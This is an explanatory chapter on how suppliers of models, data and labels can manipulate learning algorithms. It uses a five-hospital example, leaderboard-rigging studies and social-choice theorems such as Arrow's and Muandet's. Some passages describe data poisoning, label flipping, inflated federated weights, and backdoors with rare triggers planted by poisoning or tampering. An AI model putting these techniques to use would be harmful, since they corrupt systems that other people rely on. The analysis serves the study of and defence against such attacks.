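# How suppliers of models, data and labels can manipulate a learning algorithm

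## Who supplies a learning algorithm, and how a supplier can change what it learns

A learning algorithm uses data to choose one rule, or model, from many candidates. Spam filters, programs that read medical scans and chatbots are all produced this way. In practice, much of the material the algorithm uses comes from suppliers, meaning parties outside the learner's control that provide candidate models, data or labels. Textbooks usually assume instead that one party owns the data, draws up the candidates and runs the test. Suppliers have their own interests, and what they insert, withhold or misreport can change which rule the algorithm chooses. Research on this problem draws on computer security, which treats the supplier as an attacker, and on social choice theory, the mathematics of voting, which treats the supplier as a voter with preferences.

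### Five hospitals choose a model

Suppose five hospitals want to adopt a single model that reads tissue scans and reports whether a tumour is present. Each candidate model is a *hypothesis*, and the candidates together form the *menu*. *Loss* is the penalty for one prediction, here 1 for a wrong reading and 0 for a right one. The *risk* of a hypothesis at a hospital is its average loss over every patient the hospital might ever see, which here is its error rate. The hospitals can't compute that average, so they use the average loss on a sample of scans instead.

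A *source* is one origin of data, such as a hospital. Sources need separate treatment because a model can do well on data from one and badly on data from another. For instance, hospitals stain tissue differently, and models learn the difference. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that every general-purpose pathology model it evaluated strongly encoded which centre an image came from. When classifiers built on these models mistook one cancer type for another, the mistakes were traced to other images from the same centre.

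The invented error rates below, in per cent, will serve for the rest of the section.

| Model | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 | 12 | 9.0 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 9.4 |
| C | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 11.6 |

An *aggregation rule* turns the results from several sources into one choice. The most familiar is *empirical risk minimisation*, which chooses the hypothesis with the lowest average loss on the data. If each hospital contributes 1,000 scans and the network pools them, this rule picks A. (*Impossibility of Collective Intelligence* by Muandet (2022) reserves the term "empirical risk minimisation" for minimising risk on a single source and treats pooling as a separate baseline.) The network could instead let each hospital rank the models and award points by rank. Many systems contain an aggregation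 rule that nobody chose as an aggregation rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* by An and Du (2026) argues that a loss function acts as one whenever the data come from people who disagree.

### Who supplies what

According to *AI Supply Chains* (2025), one organisation, often one researcher, used to build a predictive model from data collection to evaluation. That has changed a good deal. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched public documents from November 2022 to October 2026, starting from 36 large model providers, and found relationships among about 9,700 organisations. The true network is larger, since private deals leave no public document. The network also includes chip makers and sources of capital, who matter less here than suppliers of models, data and labels.

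Model developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral supply base models, large general-purpose models that other firms adapt. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two firms that train OpenAI models further on their own legal documents to make assistants for lawyers. The developer provides the model and computing infrastructure, while the firms provide the specialised data. Whatever the developer put into the base model therefore becomes part of the firms' products.

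Web authors supply much of the text on which developers train base models, mostly without intending to. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the United States standards agency's guide to attacks on machine learning, lists scraping data from many public sources as a point of exposure to attack. At that scale, no single party knows where all the data came from. Some of its creators may be AI systems, as *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) points out.

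Data vendors sell material that is not available on the web. Cen and colleagues name Scale AI and Mercor as companies that source and annotate training data, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) lists labelling services among the intermediaries between raw data and training. Vendors rely on *labellers*, the people or systems that supply labels or judge which of two answers is better. Chatbot developers fit a *reward model* to these comparisons and use it to score the chatbot's answers during training, so a labeller's judgement can affect answers that the labeller never sees.

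User groups come last in the chain, but they also supply data at its start, because developers use data from deployed products to improve the next model. Some of that data is deliberately fabricated. *Strategyproof Learning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2021) cites fake reviews, coordinated campaigns posing as grassroots opinion, and a report that Facebook removed 15 billion fake accounts in two years.

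### What an inserted hypothesis can do

A supplier of models can add a candidate to the menu. This changes what the algorithm learns in the intended way if the candidate is good and wins. It can also change the result in three other ways, which cause problems.

**Adding a losing model can change which model wins.** Suppose each hospital gives 1 point to the better of two models and 0 to the worse, and A beats B by 3 points to 2. The developer of B then submits C, which does worse than B at every hospital, and each hospital now gives 2, 1 and 0 points to its first, second and third choices. Hospitals 1 to 3 rank the models A, B, C, while hospitals 4 and 5 rank them B, C, A. B now wins with 7 points to A's 6 and C's 2, although every hospital still ranks A and B in the same order as before. A rule is *menu-dependent* if its choice between two options can change when a third, unchosen option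 is added or removed; the next section gives the formal conditions. Averaging the error rates avoids the problem here, because C's results don't affect A's average of 9.0 or B's of 9.4.

Published rankings show the same behaviour. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) gives an example using mean win rate, the share of rivals a model beats, averaged over tasks. A model scoring 12, 12 and 8 on three tasks leads one scoring 10, 10 and 10. When a third model scoring 9, 9 and 9 joins, the first two tie. In *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues used over 100,000 real votes from LMArena, a public site where visitors compare answers from anonymous models. They added ten simulated copies of whichever existing model most helped a chosen target. The target usually rose by 1 to 7 places, and by as many as 15. They assumed that a copy would win and lose exactly as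 its original had, so the figures show what the ranking method permits rather than what a developer could count on. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) found that removing one influential competitor could also move as many as 28 others.

**A candidate can win because its score is noisy.** A and B are 0.4 points apart on average. On 5,000 scans, the standard error of an error rate near 9 per cent is also about 0.4 points, so chance could easily reverse their order. A supplier can exploit this by submitting ten variants exactly as good as B. If their errors were independent, the lowest of the ten measured error rates would average about 8.8 per cent, which beats A. Variants of one model tend to fail on the same scans, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

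Scores also depend on who judges. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared crowd workers with experts as judges of six language models and found that switching judges changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points. Two models less than about 4.3 points apart therefore have at least a 5 per cent chance of swapping ranks. None of the six models changed rank. But if ten models were spread evenly over the same range, the same variation would change the rank of at least one with probability 0.86, and with twenty models a change would be nearly certain.

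**A candidate model can be harmful even if its score is accurate**, because the score covers only the inputs in the test. This can happen by accident. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for such failures, includes tumour images from five hospitals and tests models on a hospital absent from training, where accuracy can drop. A supplier can also cause such a failure deliberately with a *backdoor*, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Vassilev and colleagues note that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or it would spoil the model's ordinary performance and arouse suspicion. Collecting more ordinary scans would reduce the noise in the hospitals' scores, and switching to averages would remove C's influence, but neither would expose a backdoor.

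### What a supplier of data can do

Suppose A and B are the only options and the scans are pooled. Over 5,000 scans, A makes 450 errors and B makes 470. Hospital 5 does better with B and has four ways to reverse this result.

It can change its *weight*. Pooling is a special case of a weighted sum, in which the overall risk of a hypothesis h is

r(h) = w₁r₁(h) + w₂r₂(h) + … + w₅r₅(h),

where rᵢ(h) is its risk at hospital i and wᵢ is the weight of that hospital. The same sum appears in federated learning, where hospitals train a model jointly by sending updates to a central server while their records stay at home. The standard method weights each participant by the size of its data set, as *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) describes. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) points out the weakness: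 participants declare that size themselves, and the server cannot check it. If hospital 5 claims 2,000 scans, A and B tie. If it claims 3,000, B wins by roughly 9.6 per cent to 9.9, and not one record has changed.

The hospital can supply *false labels*. It picks scans that A reads correctly and B misreads, and reverses their recorded diagnoses. Each reversal adds one error to A's count and removes one from B's, so reversing eleven labels, about 0.2 per cent of the data, is enough.

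The supplier can *add examples*. Adding 21 scans that A misreads and B reads correctly would bring A to 471 errors, one more than B's 470. All 21 could be genuine scans with correct labels.

A supplier can also *withhold examples*. Dropping twenty-one scans that A reads correctly and B misreads leaves A at 450 errors and B at 449. An inspector who checked the remaining records would find nothing wrong with any of them. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* gives a similar case for test results. A model with win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 averages 0.6. If its developer never reports the zero, a rule that skips missing entries raises its average to 0.9, which puts it ahead of a model with a steady 0.8. People can also withhold data together. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025), which studies users who coordinate their data, cites earlier work on "data strikes"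 against technology companies.

The counts are this small because A and B are close and hospital 5 knows both models' outputs on every scan. A supplier rarely knows that much. The effect of one record is also much harder to work out when an algorithm fits a model to the data instead of picking one from a short list, as the network did. A later section covers how many documents it takes to poison a language model.

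*Poisoning* means adding or altering training data to change what the model learns. It covers false labels and hostile additions but not withholding. Vassilev and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include altering a model's internal parameters directly. Poisoning and backdoors often occur together, since poisoning the data is one way to plant a backdoor. A supplier can also plant one by tampering with the finished model.

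### Strategic and malicious suppliers

Hospital 5 has an understandable motive, because B works better on its own patients. It is a *strategic* supplier, one that wants a particular outcome and responds to incentives. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) surveys the usual model of such behaviour, in which the learner announces a rule and each participant then reports whatever maximises the value of the outcome minus the cost of the change. A learner who knows those values and costs can work out the response in advance and choose the rule accordingly. The survey covers people who alter facts about themselves, such as loan applicants who open extra credit accounts. It does not cover false labels, but the same calculation applies to a hospital deciding what to report. The learner's options depend on the case. *Strategyproof Linear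 Regression in High Dimensions* (2018) sorts the research by what participants can misreport, what they want, and whether the learner may pay them.

A *malicious* supplier may do anything within a set limit, such as a maximum number of records or hospitals under its control, and the designer assumes nothing about its aims. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that strategic suppliers are probably more common and that defences against malicious suppliers do not protect against them. Those defences usually assume that the great majority of participants are honest, which is false if most are strategic. They also often discard reports that look unusual, which excludes minority views when participants sincerely disagree.

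The same false label could come from either kind of supplier, and some suppliers fit both descriptions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats test data sets as voters and models as candidates, so a developer who trains a model on the test sets has a preferred winner and a limited budget, like someone bribing voters. The distinction is therefore mostly about what a designer can safely rely on. If suppliers respond to incentives, the designer can try to remove the reward for lying. If they may do anything, no reward or penalty is sure to work, and the designer needs a worst-case guarantee, meaning a limit on the damage that holds whatever the supplier does within its budget.

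An aggregation rule is *strategyproof* if no supplier can gain by lying. Suppose the hospitals have settled on a model and must now agree on the score, from 0 to 100, above which it raises an alarm. Hospitals 1 to 5 prefer 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 respectively, and each wants the result as close as possible to its own figure. If the network takes the mean, honest reports give 50, but hospital 5 can raise the result to 56 by reporting 100 instead of 70. If the network takes the median, any report of 50 or more from hospital 5 leaves the result at 50, and a lower report moves the result further from 70, so hospital 5 cannot gain by lying. Strategyproofness usually reduces accuracy, even in simple learning problems, as Balkanski and Zhu (2024) note in *Strategyproof Learning with Advice*.

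A malicious hospital 5 would not mind moving the result away from 70, so it could report 0 and bring the median down to 40. It could not bring it any lower, because with the other four reports at 30, 40, 50 and 60, the median stays between 40 and 50 whatever the fifth report is. This bound holds whatever the hospital's motives are, but it depends on a limit on how many hospitals are malicious, since any three of the five could together set whatever threshold they liked. Strategyproofness holds even if all five hospitals are strategic, provided the designer is right about what they want.

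## An impossibility theorem for learning from several sources

The five hospitals could choose between two simple rules. Awarding points by rank let a losing model change the winner. Pooling the scans prevented that, but it let hospital 5 reverse the result by overstating its size. Muandet proved in 2022 that any algorithm that satisfies a short list of conditions, most of them hard to object to, must follow a single source and ignore the others. Two of those conditions correspond closely to the weaknesses of the hospitals' two rules.

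### Arrow's theorem

Muandet's result adapts a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950. Arrow wanted a method for turning individuals' rankings into one collective ranking. A majority vote on each pair of alternatives can fail to produce such a ranking, though it looks like the natural method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the standard example, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Voter 1 ranks three alternatives x, y, z, voter 2 ranks them y, z, x, and voter 3 ranks them z, x, y. Two of the three voters prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x, so whichever alternative wins, a majority prefers another.

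Arrow showed that, with at least two voters and three alternatives, no method of combining the voters' rankings meets all four of the following requirements. The method must produce a collective ranking whatever the voters' rankings are. It must put x above y if every voter does. The collective order of x and y must depend only on how voters rank x against y. Finally, no voter may be a dictator, meaning someone whose strict preferences always prevail.

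The methods Arrow studied take only rankings as input. He thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, so information about the strength of preferences would have been useless. Learning algorithms receive numbers, and whether a similar impossibility result applies to them depends largely on whether they may use those numbers.

### Muandet's conditions

In Muandet's version, sources replace voters and hypotheses replace alternatives. The following error rates for three models are an invented example.

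| Model | Hospitals 1 to 3 (each) | Hospitals 4 and 5 (each) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.112 |
| g | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.116 |
| h | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.168 |

A table like this is a *risk profile*. It lists the risks r₁(h), …, rₙ(h) of every hypothesis h at the n sources. Given a profile, an aggregation rule determines how the algorithm chooses from any menu M. The set of hypotheses it selects, L(M), usually has one member but may have several if there are ties. The rule has to work for every possible profile.

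*Internal consistency* concerns what happens when the menu changes but the profile does not. It consists of two properties from the economic theory of rational choice. Let G be a menu contained in a larger menu F.

- *Property α*: if h is in L(F) and in G, then h is in L(G). A hypothesis that the algorithm selects from a large menu must still win after some of its rivals leave. For instance, an algorithm that selects a particular cubic from all polynomials of degree below ten must select the same cubic from those of degree below five.
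- *Property β*: if h is in G and in L(F), then L(G) ⊆ L(F). When two hypotheses tie on the small menu, enlarging the menu cannot separate them. Either both stay selected or both drop out.

Muandet proves that an algorithm has both properties if it gives each hypothesis a number that does not depend on which other hypotheses are available, then selects the hypothesis with the lowest number. Most standard training objectives, including empirical risk minimisation, work this way. Points for rank and win rates do not meet the condition because they depend on the other hypotheses available.

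Four more conditions govern how the algorithm treats its sources.

- *Pareto optimality*: if rᵢ(f) < rᵢ(g) at every source i, then L({f, g}) = {f}. A model that is better everywhere wins.
- *Independence of irrelevant hypotheses*: take two profiles r and r′, and let L and L′ be the resulting algorithms. If every source orders the hypotheses on M the same way in both profiles, then L(M) = L′(M). How well other models perform makes no difference.
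- *Invariance restriction*: if rᵢ(h) = aᵢ + bᵢr′ᵢ(h) at every source, with every bᵢ positive, then L(M) = L′(M) for every menu. Each source may shift its losses by a constant or express them in another unit without affecting the result.
- *Collective intelligence*: there is no source i such that, for every pair f, g and every profile, rᵢ(f) < rᵢ(g) implies L({f, g}) = {f}. This is Arrow's ban on dictators.

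Muandet proves that with three or more sources, no internally consistent algorithm satisfies all four. A corollary is that if you give up collective intelligence and keep the other three, the only algorithm left is the one that minimises risk at a single source.

The argument for the invariance restriction is that losses from different sources may have no common unit. Muandet imagines a new COVID-19 diagnosis system that improves on the old one by the same margin at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore and Siriraj Hospital in Thailand, and asks whether both hospitals have benefited equally. If nobody can tell, the algorithm should not trade a gain at one against a loss at the other. Muandet also says invariance makes algorithms immune to "trivial manipulations", which is true in a narrow sense. It prevents a hospital from gaining influence by multiplying its losses by ten, but it does not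 stop a hospital from changing the order of its losses.

### How the proof works

The proof begins by showing that the algorithm can use only each source's ranking. Suppose hospital 1 reports errors of 0.10 for f and 0.12 for g in one profile, and 0.10 and 0.30 in another. Multiplying the first pair by 10 and subtracting 0.9 gives the second pair. A similar adjustment exists at every source, as long as the same model is better there in both profiles. By the invariance restriction, these adjustments do not affect the choice. After them, the two profiles contain the same numbers for f and g, so by independence the algorithm must choose between f and g the same way in both. Internal consistency extends this from pairs to whole menus, because α and β together imply that the algorithm follows one complete, transitive ordering of the hypotheses.

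The rest of the proof follows the proof of Arrow's theorem. A set D of sources is *decisive* for f over g if the algorithm selects only f from {f, g} whenever every source in D gives f the lower risk, whatever the other sources report. Pareto optimality makes the set of all sources decisive for every pair. The proof then uses two lemmas to shrink this decisive set to a single source.

**A set of sources that is decisive for one pair of models is decisive for every pair.** Suppose D is decisive for f over g, and consider another pair, p and q. Let every source in D rank the four models p, f, g, q, from best to worst. Let every other source put p above f and g above q, and leave the rest of its ranking open. By Pareto optimality, p beats f and g beats q. Since D is decisive for f over g, f beats g, so p beats q by transitivity. The sources outside D could have ranked p and q either way, so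 D alone determines that p beats q.

**A decisive set with two or more members contains a smaller one.** Suppose D is split into two parts, D₁ and D₂. Suppose also that every source in D₁ ranks f above both g and h, and every source in D₂ ranks both f and h above g. All of D ranks f above g, so f beats g. If f beats h however the sources outside D₁ rank those two, D₁ is decisive for f over h. Otherwise, for some rankings by those sources, h does at least as well as f, so h also beats g. Only the sources in D₂ had to rank h above g, so D₂ is decisive for h over g. By the spreading lemma, whichever part is decisive for one pair is decisive for all pairs.

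Since the number of sources is finite, repeated splitting ends with one decisive source, which collective intelligence forbids.

### Corrections to the statement

The argument is sound, but the version of June 2022 states the theorem loosely in three places.

The printed independence condition is stronger than the proof needs. It lets only rankings matter, which makes the invariance restriction redundant, because multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant never changes an order. The proof needs only that the algorithm select the same hypotheses whenever two profiles contain the same *numbers* for the hypotheses on the menu. Muandet suggests avoiding the impossibility by relaxing invariance, and the obvious rule would then be to select the model with the lowest average error. But suppose f's error at hospitals 4 and 5 rose from 0.13 to 0.20. Every hospital would rank the models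 as before, yet f's average would rise to 0.140 and g would win. The printed condition forbids this change of winner, so it rules out averaging even without invariance. The weaker condition allows averaging, and that is what "independence" means from here on.

The requirement of three sources is unnecessary. The proof uses it to split a decisive set in two, but a set of two sources can also be split. *Candidate Stability and Nonbinary Social Choice* (Ehlers and Weymark, 2001) states Arrow's theorem for two or more individuals and three or more alternatives. Muandet's remark that the result does not hold for two sources is therefore mistaken. The theorem does need at least three *hypotheses*, a condition the formal statement omits. With only two hypotheses, the hospitals could take a majority vote, return both models if there is a tie, and satisfy every condition.

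Ties also undermine the claim that only one form of algorithm is possible. An algorithm that minimises the error at hospital 1 and breaks ties by the error at hospital 2 satisfies every condition except collective intelligence. Under the corollary, it should therefore simply minimise one source's risk, but it also uses the error at hospital 2. Ehlers and Weymark's definition of a dictator correctly allows for this, because it requires only that the selected options be among the dictator's best and lets something else decide between them. In practice, two good models will quite often tie, because with 1,000 scans per hospital, error rates move in steps of 0.001.

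Muandet has since softened the presentation. The 2022 abstract called it "theoretically impossible" to design a rational algorithm that learns across different sources. The 2023 workshop version claimed that doing so requires giving up at least one basic property. The May 2025 revision was retitled *(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence*, and its abstract describes a trade-off. A trade-off is the better reading, because the theorem shows which conditions cannot all hold together but not which of them a learner should drop.

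I would also discount the benchmark results that Muandet presents as agreeing with the theorem. In published comparisons, methods designed to learn across sources have failed to beat standard empirical risk minimisation. But the baseline in those comparisons pools data from all the training sources, which violates the invariance restriction. It is therefore not the single-source algorithm that the corollary describes, and we can learn little about the theorem from its success.

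### What the conditions mean for manipulation

Internal consistency matters most to a supplier of models. Suppose the hospitals' menu is G, a supplier adds h to make the menu F, and the algorithm still selects at least one member of G. By α, it would also have selected that member from G alone. By β, everything it selected from G stays selected. The old result is therefore unchanged, except that h may tie with it. Ehlers and Weymark call this combined property *Arrow's choice axiom*. So **an added hypothesis can change the outcome only by being chosen itself.** Muandet notes that on a finite menu, an internally consistent algorithm always behaves as if it gave each hypothesis a fixed score and picked the lowest.

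Even with this protection, a backdoored model can still be chosen, and so can a mediocre one with a lucky score. The ordering is also fixed only for a given risk profile, so a supplier can change the ordering by changing the data.

The rule that adds up ranks lacks even this protection. Without h, model f ranks 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 at the five hospitals, for a total of 7, and g ranks 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, for a total of 8. The lower total wins, so the network adopts f. When h is added, f drops to third place at hospitals 4 and 5. The totals become 9 for f, 8 for g and 13 for h, so g wins. A losing entry has changed the winner, as model C did in the previous section. This violates property α, because the rule selects g from {f, g, h} but not from {f, g}. Since h is worse than g at every hospital, g's developer could have made h by damaging a copy of g.

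Ranking models against a fixed reference list restores internal consistency, because changing the menu no longer changes their ranks. If the list is f, g and h, the network selects g whether or not h is available for adoption. But the choice between f and g then depends on how well h performs, which violates independence. A supplier can therefore influence the choice by getting h onto the list rather than the menu.

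The average error has no such problem: f beats g by 0.112 to 0.116 whether h is there or not. Its weakness lies in the invariance restriction. If hospital 5 again claims three times its real number of scans, the weighted totals are

f: 3 × 0.10 + 0.13 + 3 × 0.13 = 0.82

g: 3 × 0.12 + 0.11 + 3 × 0.11 = 0.80

and g wins. Tripling a hospital's weight has the same effect on the sum as tripling its losses, and invariance says that tripling a hospital's losses should make no difference.

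| Rule | From {f, g} | From {f, g, h} | From {f, g}, with hospital 5's losses tripled | Condition it violates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of ranks | f | g | f | Internal consistency |
| Average error | f | f | g | Invariance restriction |
| Hospital 1 alone | f | f | f | Collective intelligence |

Suppliers of data can therefore manipulate the average, and suppliers of either hypotheses or data can manipulate the rank rule. A hospital can submit a false ranking, and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, covered in a later section, shows that practically every voting rule sometimes rewards this. Hospital 5 could also register as three hospitals. The rank totals for f and g would then be 11 and 10, and g would win without a third model. Muandet's theorem assumes a fixed list of sources, so it doesn't cover invented ones.

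### Candidates who withdraw

A supplier can also change the result by withdrawing a model. Social choice theory calls this *strategic candidacy*, and the main result is in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures* (Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton, 2001). Candidates first decide whether to stand, and voters then choose among those who do. The winner can depend only on how the voters rank the candidates who stand. A voting procedure satisfies *unanimity* if a candidate whom every voter ranks first always wins. It is *candidate stable* if no losing candidate can change the winner by withdrawing when all the others stand.

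Every procedure with both properties is dictatorial, meaning that one voter's favourite wins whenever all the candidates stand or all but one do. So under any unanimous procedure that isn't dictatorial, a losing candidate can sometimes change the result by withdrawing.

In a draft of the paper, Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (1998) illustrate this with the same three rankings that produce Condorcet's circle. The voters first decide between x and y, and the winner then faces z. All the voters know that x would lose to z in the final and y would beat z, so they treat the first vote as a choice between z and y. Voters 1 and 2 prefer y, which wins. If z withdraws, x beats y by two votes to one. So if candidate z prefers x to y, z gains by withdrawing from an election it would have lost.

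Rules that award points by rank have the same weakness. *New Results on Equilibria in Strategic Candidacy* (Lang, Maudet and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with seven voters and four candidates. A candidate gets 3 points for each first place, 2 for each second, 1 for each third and 0 for each fourth. Candidate c wins with 12 points, and a, b and d have 10 each. If d withdraws and the voters' rankings otherwise stay the same, a wins with 8 points to 7 for c and 6 for b. Since d prefers a to c, d gains by withdrawing.

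This result does not follow directly from Arrow's theorem, because candidate stability is a weak requirement. For a rule that always selects exactly one hypothesis, it amounts to property α applied only to the full menu and to menus with one hypothesis missing. The rule's choices from smaller menus need not be consistent. Ehlers and Weymark found a short proof that works despite this. They first show that the procedure can never select a candidate y if every voter prefers the same other candidate x to y. If it did, we could move the candidates other than x and y to the bottom of every ranking, one at a time. Stability ensures that x never becomes the winner, yet by the end every voter ranks x first, which contradicts unanimity. Ehlers and Weymark then apply a version of Arrow's theorem, due to Grether and Plott, that considers only menus above a certain size.

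Requiring consistency only when a single model leaves a long menu still leads to a dictator on large menus, even though it seems a much weaker requirement than consistency everywhere. Designers of learning algorithms therefore can't rely on it as a compromise.

Sometimes candidates also vote, much as a model's developer might also supply the test data. Dutta and colleagues assume that candidates who vote rank themselves first, so when there are two or more of them, no candidate is ever everyone's favourite and the unanimity condition never applies. They therefore ignore each candidate's vote for itself when checking whether the voters agree. With that change the theorem still holds, and the dictator must be a voter who is not a candidate. If every voter is a candidate, no procedure meets the conditions. Eraslan and McLennan, in *Strategic candidacy for multivalued voting procedures*, extend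 the framework to procedures that return several winners and to voters who consider candidates tied, which brings it closer to Muandet's setting.

### Sampling from a large population

Arrow and Muandet assume that the rule receives every source's complete ranking. But a developer who collects judgements from labellers gets only a sample of a much larger population's views. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, asks whether the impossibility still holds with only a sample. Qiu's model has many issues, each with N possible outcomes. A mechanism receives randomly drawn people's rankings on randomly drawn issues and must return a ranking of the outcomes for every issue.

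Each condition must now hold with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as the sample grows. If the whole population prefers x to y, the mechanism must not needlessly reverse them. If people change their minds only about a third outcome, the collective order of x and y must stay the same. The last condition, *convergence*, is new. It requires the mechanism to settle on the same order of x and y across samples, unless the population is split exactly evenly between them. No condition against dictators is necessary, because random sampling treats people as interchangeable.

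With three or more outcomes and no restriction on the mechanism's answers, Qiu proves that no mechanism satisfies all three conditions. Collecting more judgements therefore does not remove the problem. Qiu also shows that mechanisms based on points generalise well from samples. For a finite set I of issues, a sample of order

(1/ε²)(|I| N log N + log(1/δ))

is enough to come within 2ε of the best achievable score on the population, with probability at least 1 − δ. A developer who awards points by rank will thus get a stable answer from a large enough sample, but the stable answer still depends on the menu. The case N = 2 is easier. A majority vote does well there, and independence has nothing to apply to because there is no third outcome.

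A second theorem identifies the cause of the problem more exactly. Real mechanisms often cannot give every combination of answers. Qiu's example is a jury that ranks acquittal, community service and imprisonment for several defendants. Defendant 1 stole $5,000, defendant 2 stole $50,000, and the jury may not treat the smaller theft more harshly. Moving defendant 1 towards a milder sentence never breaks that rule, so Qiu calls the milder-first order *privileged* for defendant 1. Formally, an order of two outcomes is privileged for a defendant if switching them into that order in the defendant's ranking always keeps a permitted set of answers permitted. Defendant 1's privileged orders all run from mild to harsh. For a third defendant, charged with an unrelated fraud, the jury may give any ranking. Every order is then privileged, and some of them form a circle, such as x over y, y over z and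 z over x.

If even one issue has such a circle, the impossibility holds again under somewhat stronger versions of independence and convergence. Qiu shows that the circle is also necessary, in a precise sense. Arrow's setting permits every ranking, so every issue in it has such a circle.

### Ways out

**A designer can assume that some risk profiles never occur.** Suppose the number of hospitals is odd, no hospital has ties, and majority comparisons never form a cycle. Then choosing the model that beats each rival at a majority of hospitals satisfies all the remaining conditions. In the example that model is f, which beats both g and h at hospitals 1 to 3, so adding h changes nothing. Lang and colleagues prove a similar result for elections. If a candidate who beats every other by majority is standing, and the rule always elects such a candidate, no other candidate can gain by entering or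 leaving.

Muandet points out that machine learning already relies on assumptions of this kind, for instance that tasks are related or that the same causal structure holds at every source. These assumptions are hard to test, and suppliers add to the difficulty because they help determine the profile. For example, a supplier might submit a model k with an error of 0.09 at hospital 1, 0.13 at hospitals 2 and 3, and 0.12 at hospitals 4 and 5. It beats f at hospitals 1, 4 and 5 and loses to g everywhere except hospital 1. This creates a cycle in which f beats g, g beats k and k beats f. The profile was well behaved before k was submitted, so checking the assumption then would have given no warning.

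**Losses can be made comparable across sources.** This is the escape Muandet discusses at most length, and in many applications it seems the most natural. If all the hospitals use the same unit, the rule need only be invariant to changes of the form rᵢ(h) = aᵢ + b r′ᵢ(h), where the factor b is the same everywhere. The weighted sum passes this test, because

Σ wᵢrᵢ(f) − Σ wᵢrᵢ(g) = b (Σ wᵢr′ᵢ(f) − Σ wᵢr′ᵢ(g)).

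The constants aᵢ cancel, and a positive b cannot change the sign. If the hospitals also share a zero point, they can compare levels as well as differences and could, for example, minimise the worst error at any hospital. That rule picks g, whose worst error is 0.12 against 0.13 for f, and its choice between them does not depend on h or the weights. But the rule is very sensitive to individual reports, since hospital 1, which prefers f, could switch the choice back to f by claiming that g's error there was 0.14.

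A common scale can be coarser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Arrow overlooked the possibility of asking people for grades. Suppose each hospital passes any model with an error of at most 0.12. Then f passes at three hospitals, g at five and h at two. Adding or removing other models does not change a model's count, and a hospital can give each model at most one pass. Someone still has to choose the pass mark, which can change the winner. At 0.10, f would win instead of g, with three passes to none.

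Making losses comparable does not stop suppliers from misreporting. Even if a misread scan is equally bad at every hospital, averaging lets hospital 5 gain influence by overstating how many scans it has, unless the network can check. Muandet lists privacy rules, data-protection law and the number of devices as obstacles to sharing the information needed to compare losses, and the same obstacles prevent checking. Averaging therefore seems to me a good choice where the learner can audit sizes and samples, but much riskier in federated learning, where it cannot.

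**A learner can accept menu dependence and control the menu.** It could close the list of models before anyone sees results, limit the number of entries per supplier, or forbid withdrawals. These restrictions make the rule's inconsistency harder to exploit, though they don't remove it. Muandet objects that model selection becomes extremely hard when how two models compare depends on which others are present. This is a real drawback, but learners may already face some of it. As Muandet acknowledges, enlarging the set of hypotheses can change which one a training procedure finds, even when the training objective is consistent.

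Rules also differ in whether a stable line-up exists when suppliers act strategically. Lang and colleagues looked for equilibria, meaning line-ups that no single candidate wants to leave or join. Under most rules that award points by position, some elections with four candidates have no equilibrium. The Copeland rule, which elects the candidate that beats the most rivals by majority, always has one if the number of voters is odd. An equilibrium makes the line-up predictable, but its winner may differ from the one the full list would have produced.

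**The remaining option is to let one source determine the choice.** Muandet treats this as a bad outcome, which is why the theorem matters, and for a public body serving several populations it usually would be bad. But a firm that buys models and data from strangers might reasonably choose it, if the firm has one test set that it collected itself and trusts more than anything its suppliers send. The firm would be deliberately giving up collective intelligence, along with any information the other sources could have added. In the example, if hospital 1's scans determine the choice, the network adopts f, and hospitals 4 and 5 get an error rate of 0.13 instead of the 0.11 that g would have given them.

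## Private model variants on the Arena leaderboard

A firm with no test set that it trusts can consult a public leaderboard instead. The best known for chatbots is Arena, which grew out of a collaboration between several universities. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena combines the votes into a score for each model. Its paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualised revenue, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026).

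Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names, so a developer can submit several variants of a model and release the one that scores highest. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit published in 2025, argued that a few companies had gained an unfair advantage this way. The method works even if every vote is genuine and the losing variants do not affect the ranking, because the developer chooses which result the public sees.

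### How Arena turns votes into scores

Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for estimating strength from pairwise contests. Each model i has a strength βᵢ, and the probability that a visitor prefers i to j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)).

Arena looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then converts each one to a score:

score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) β.

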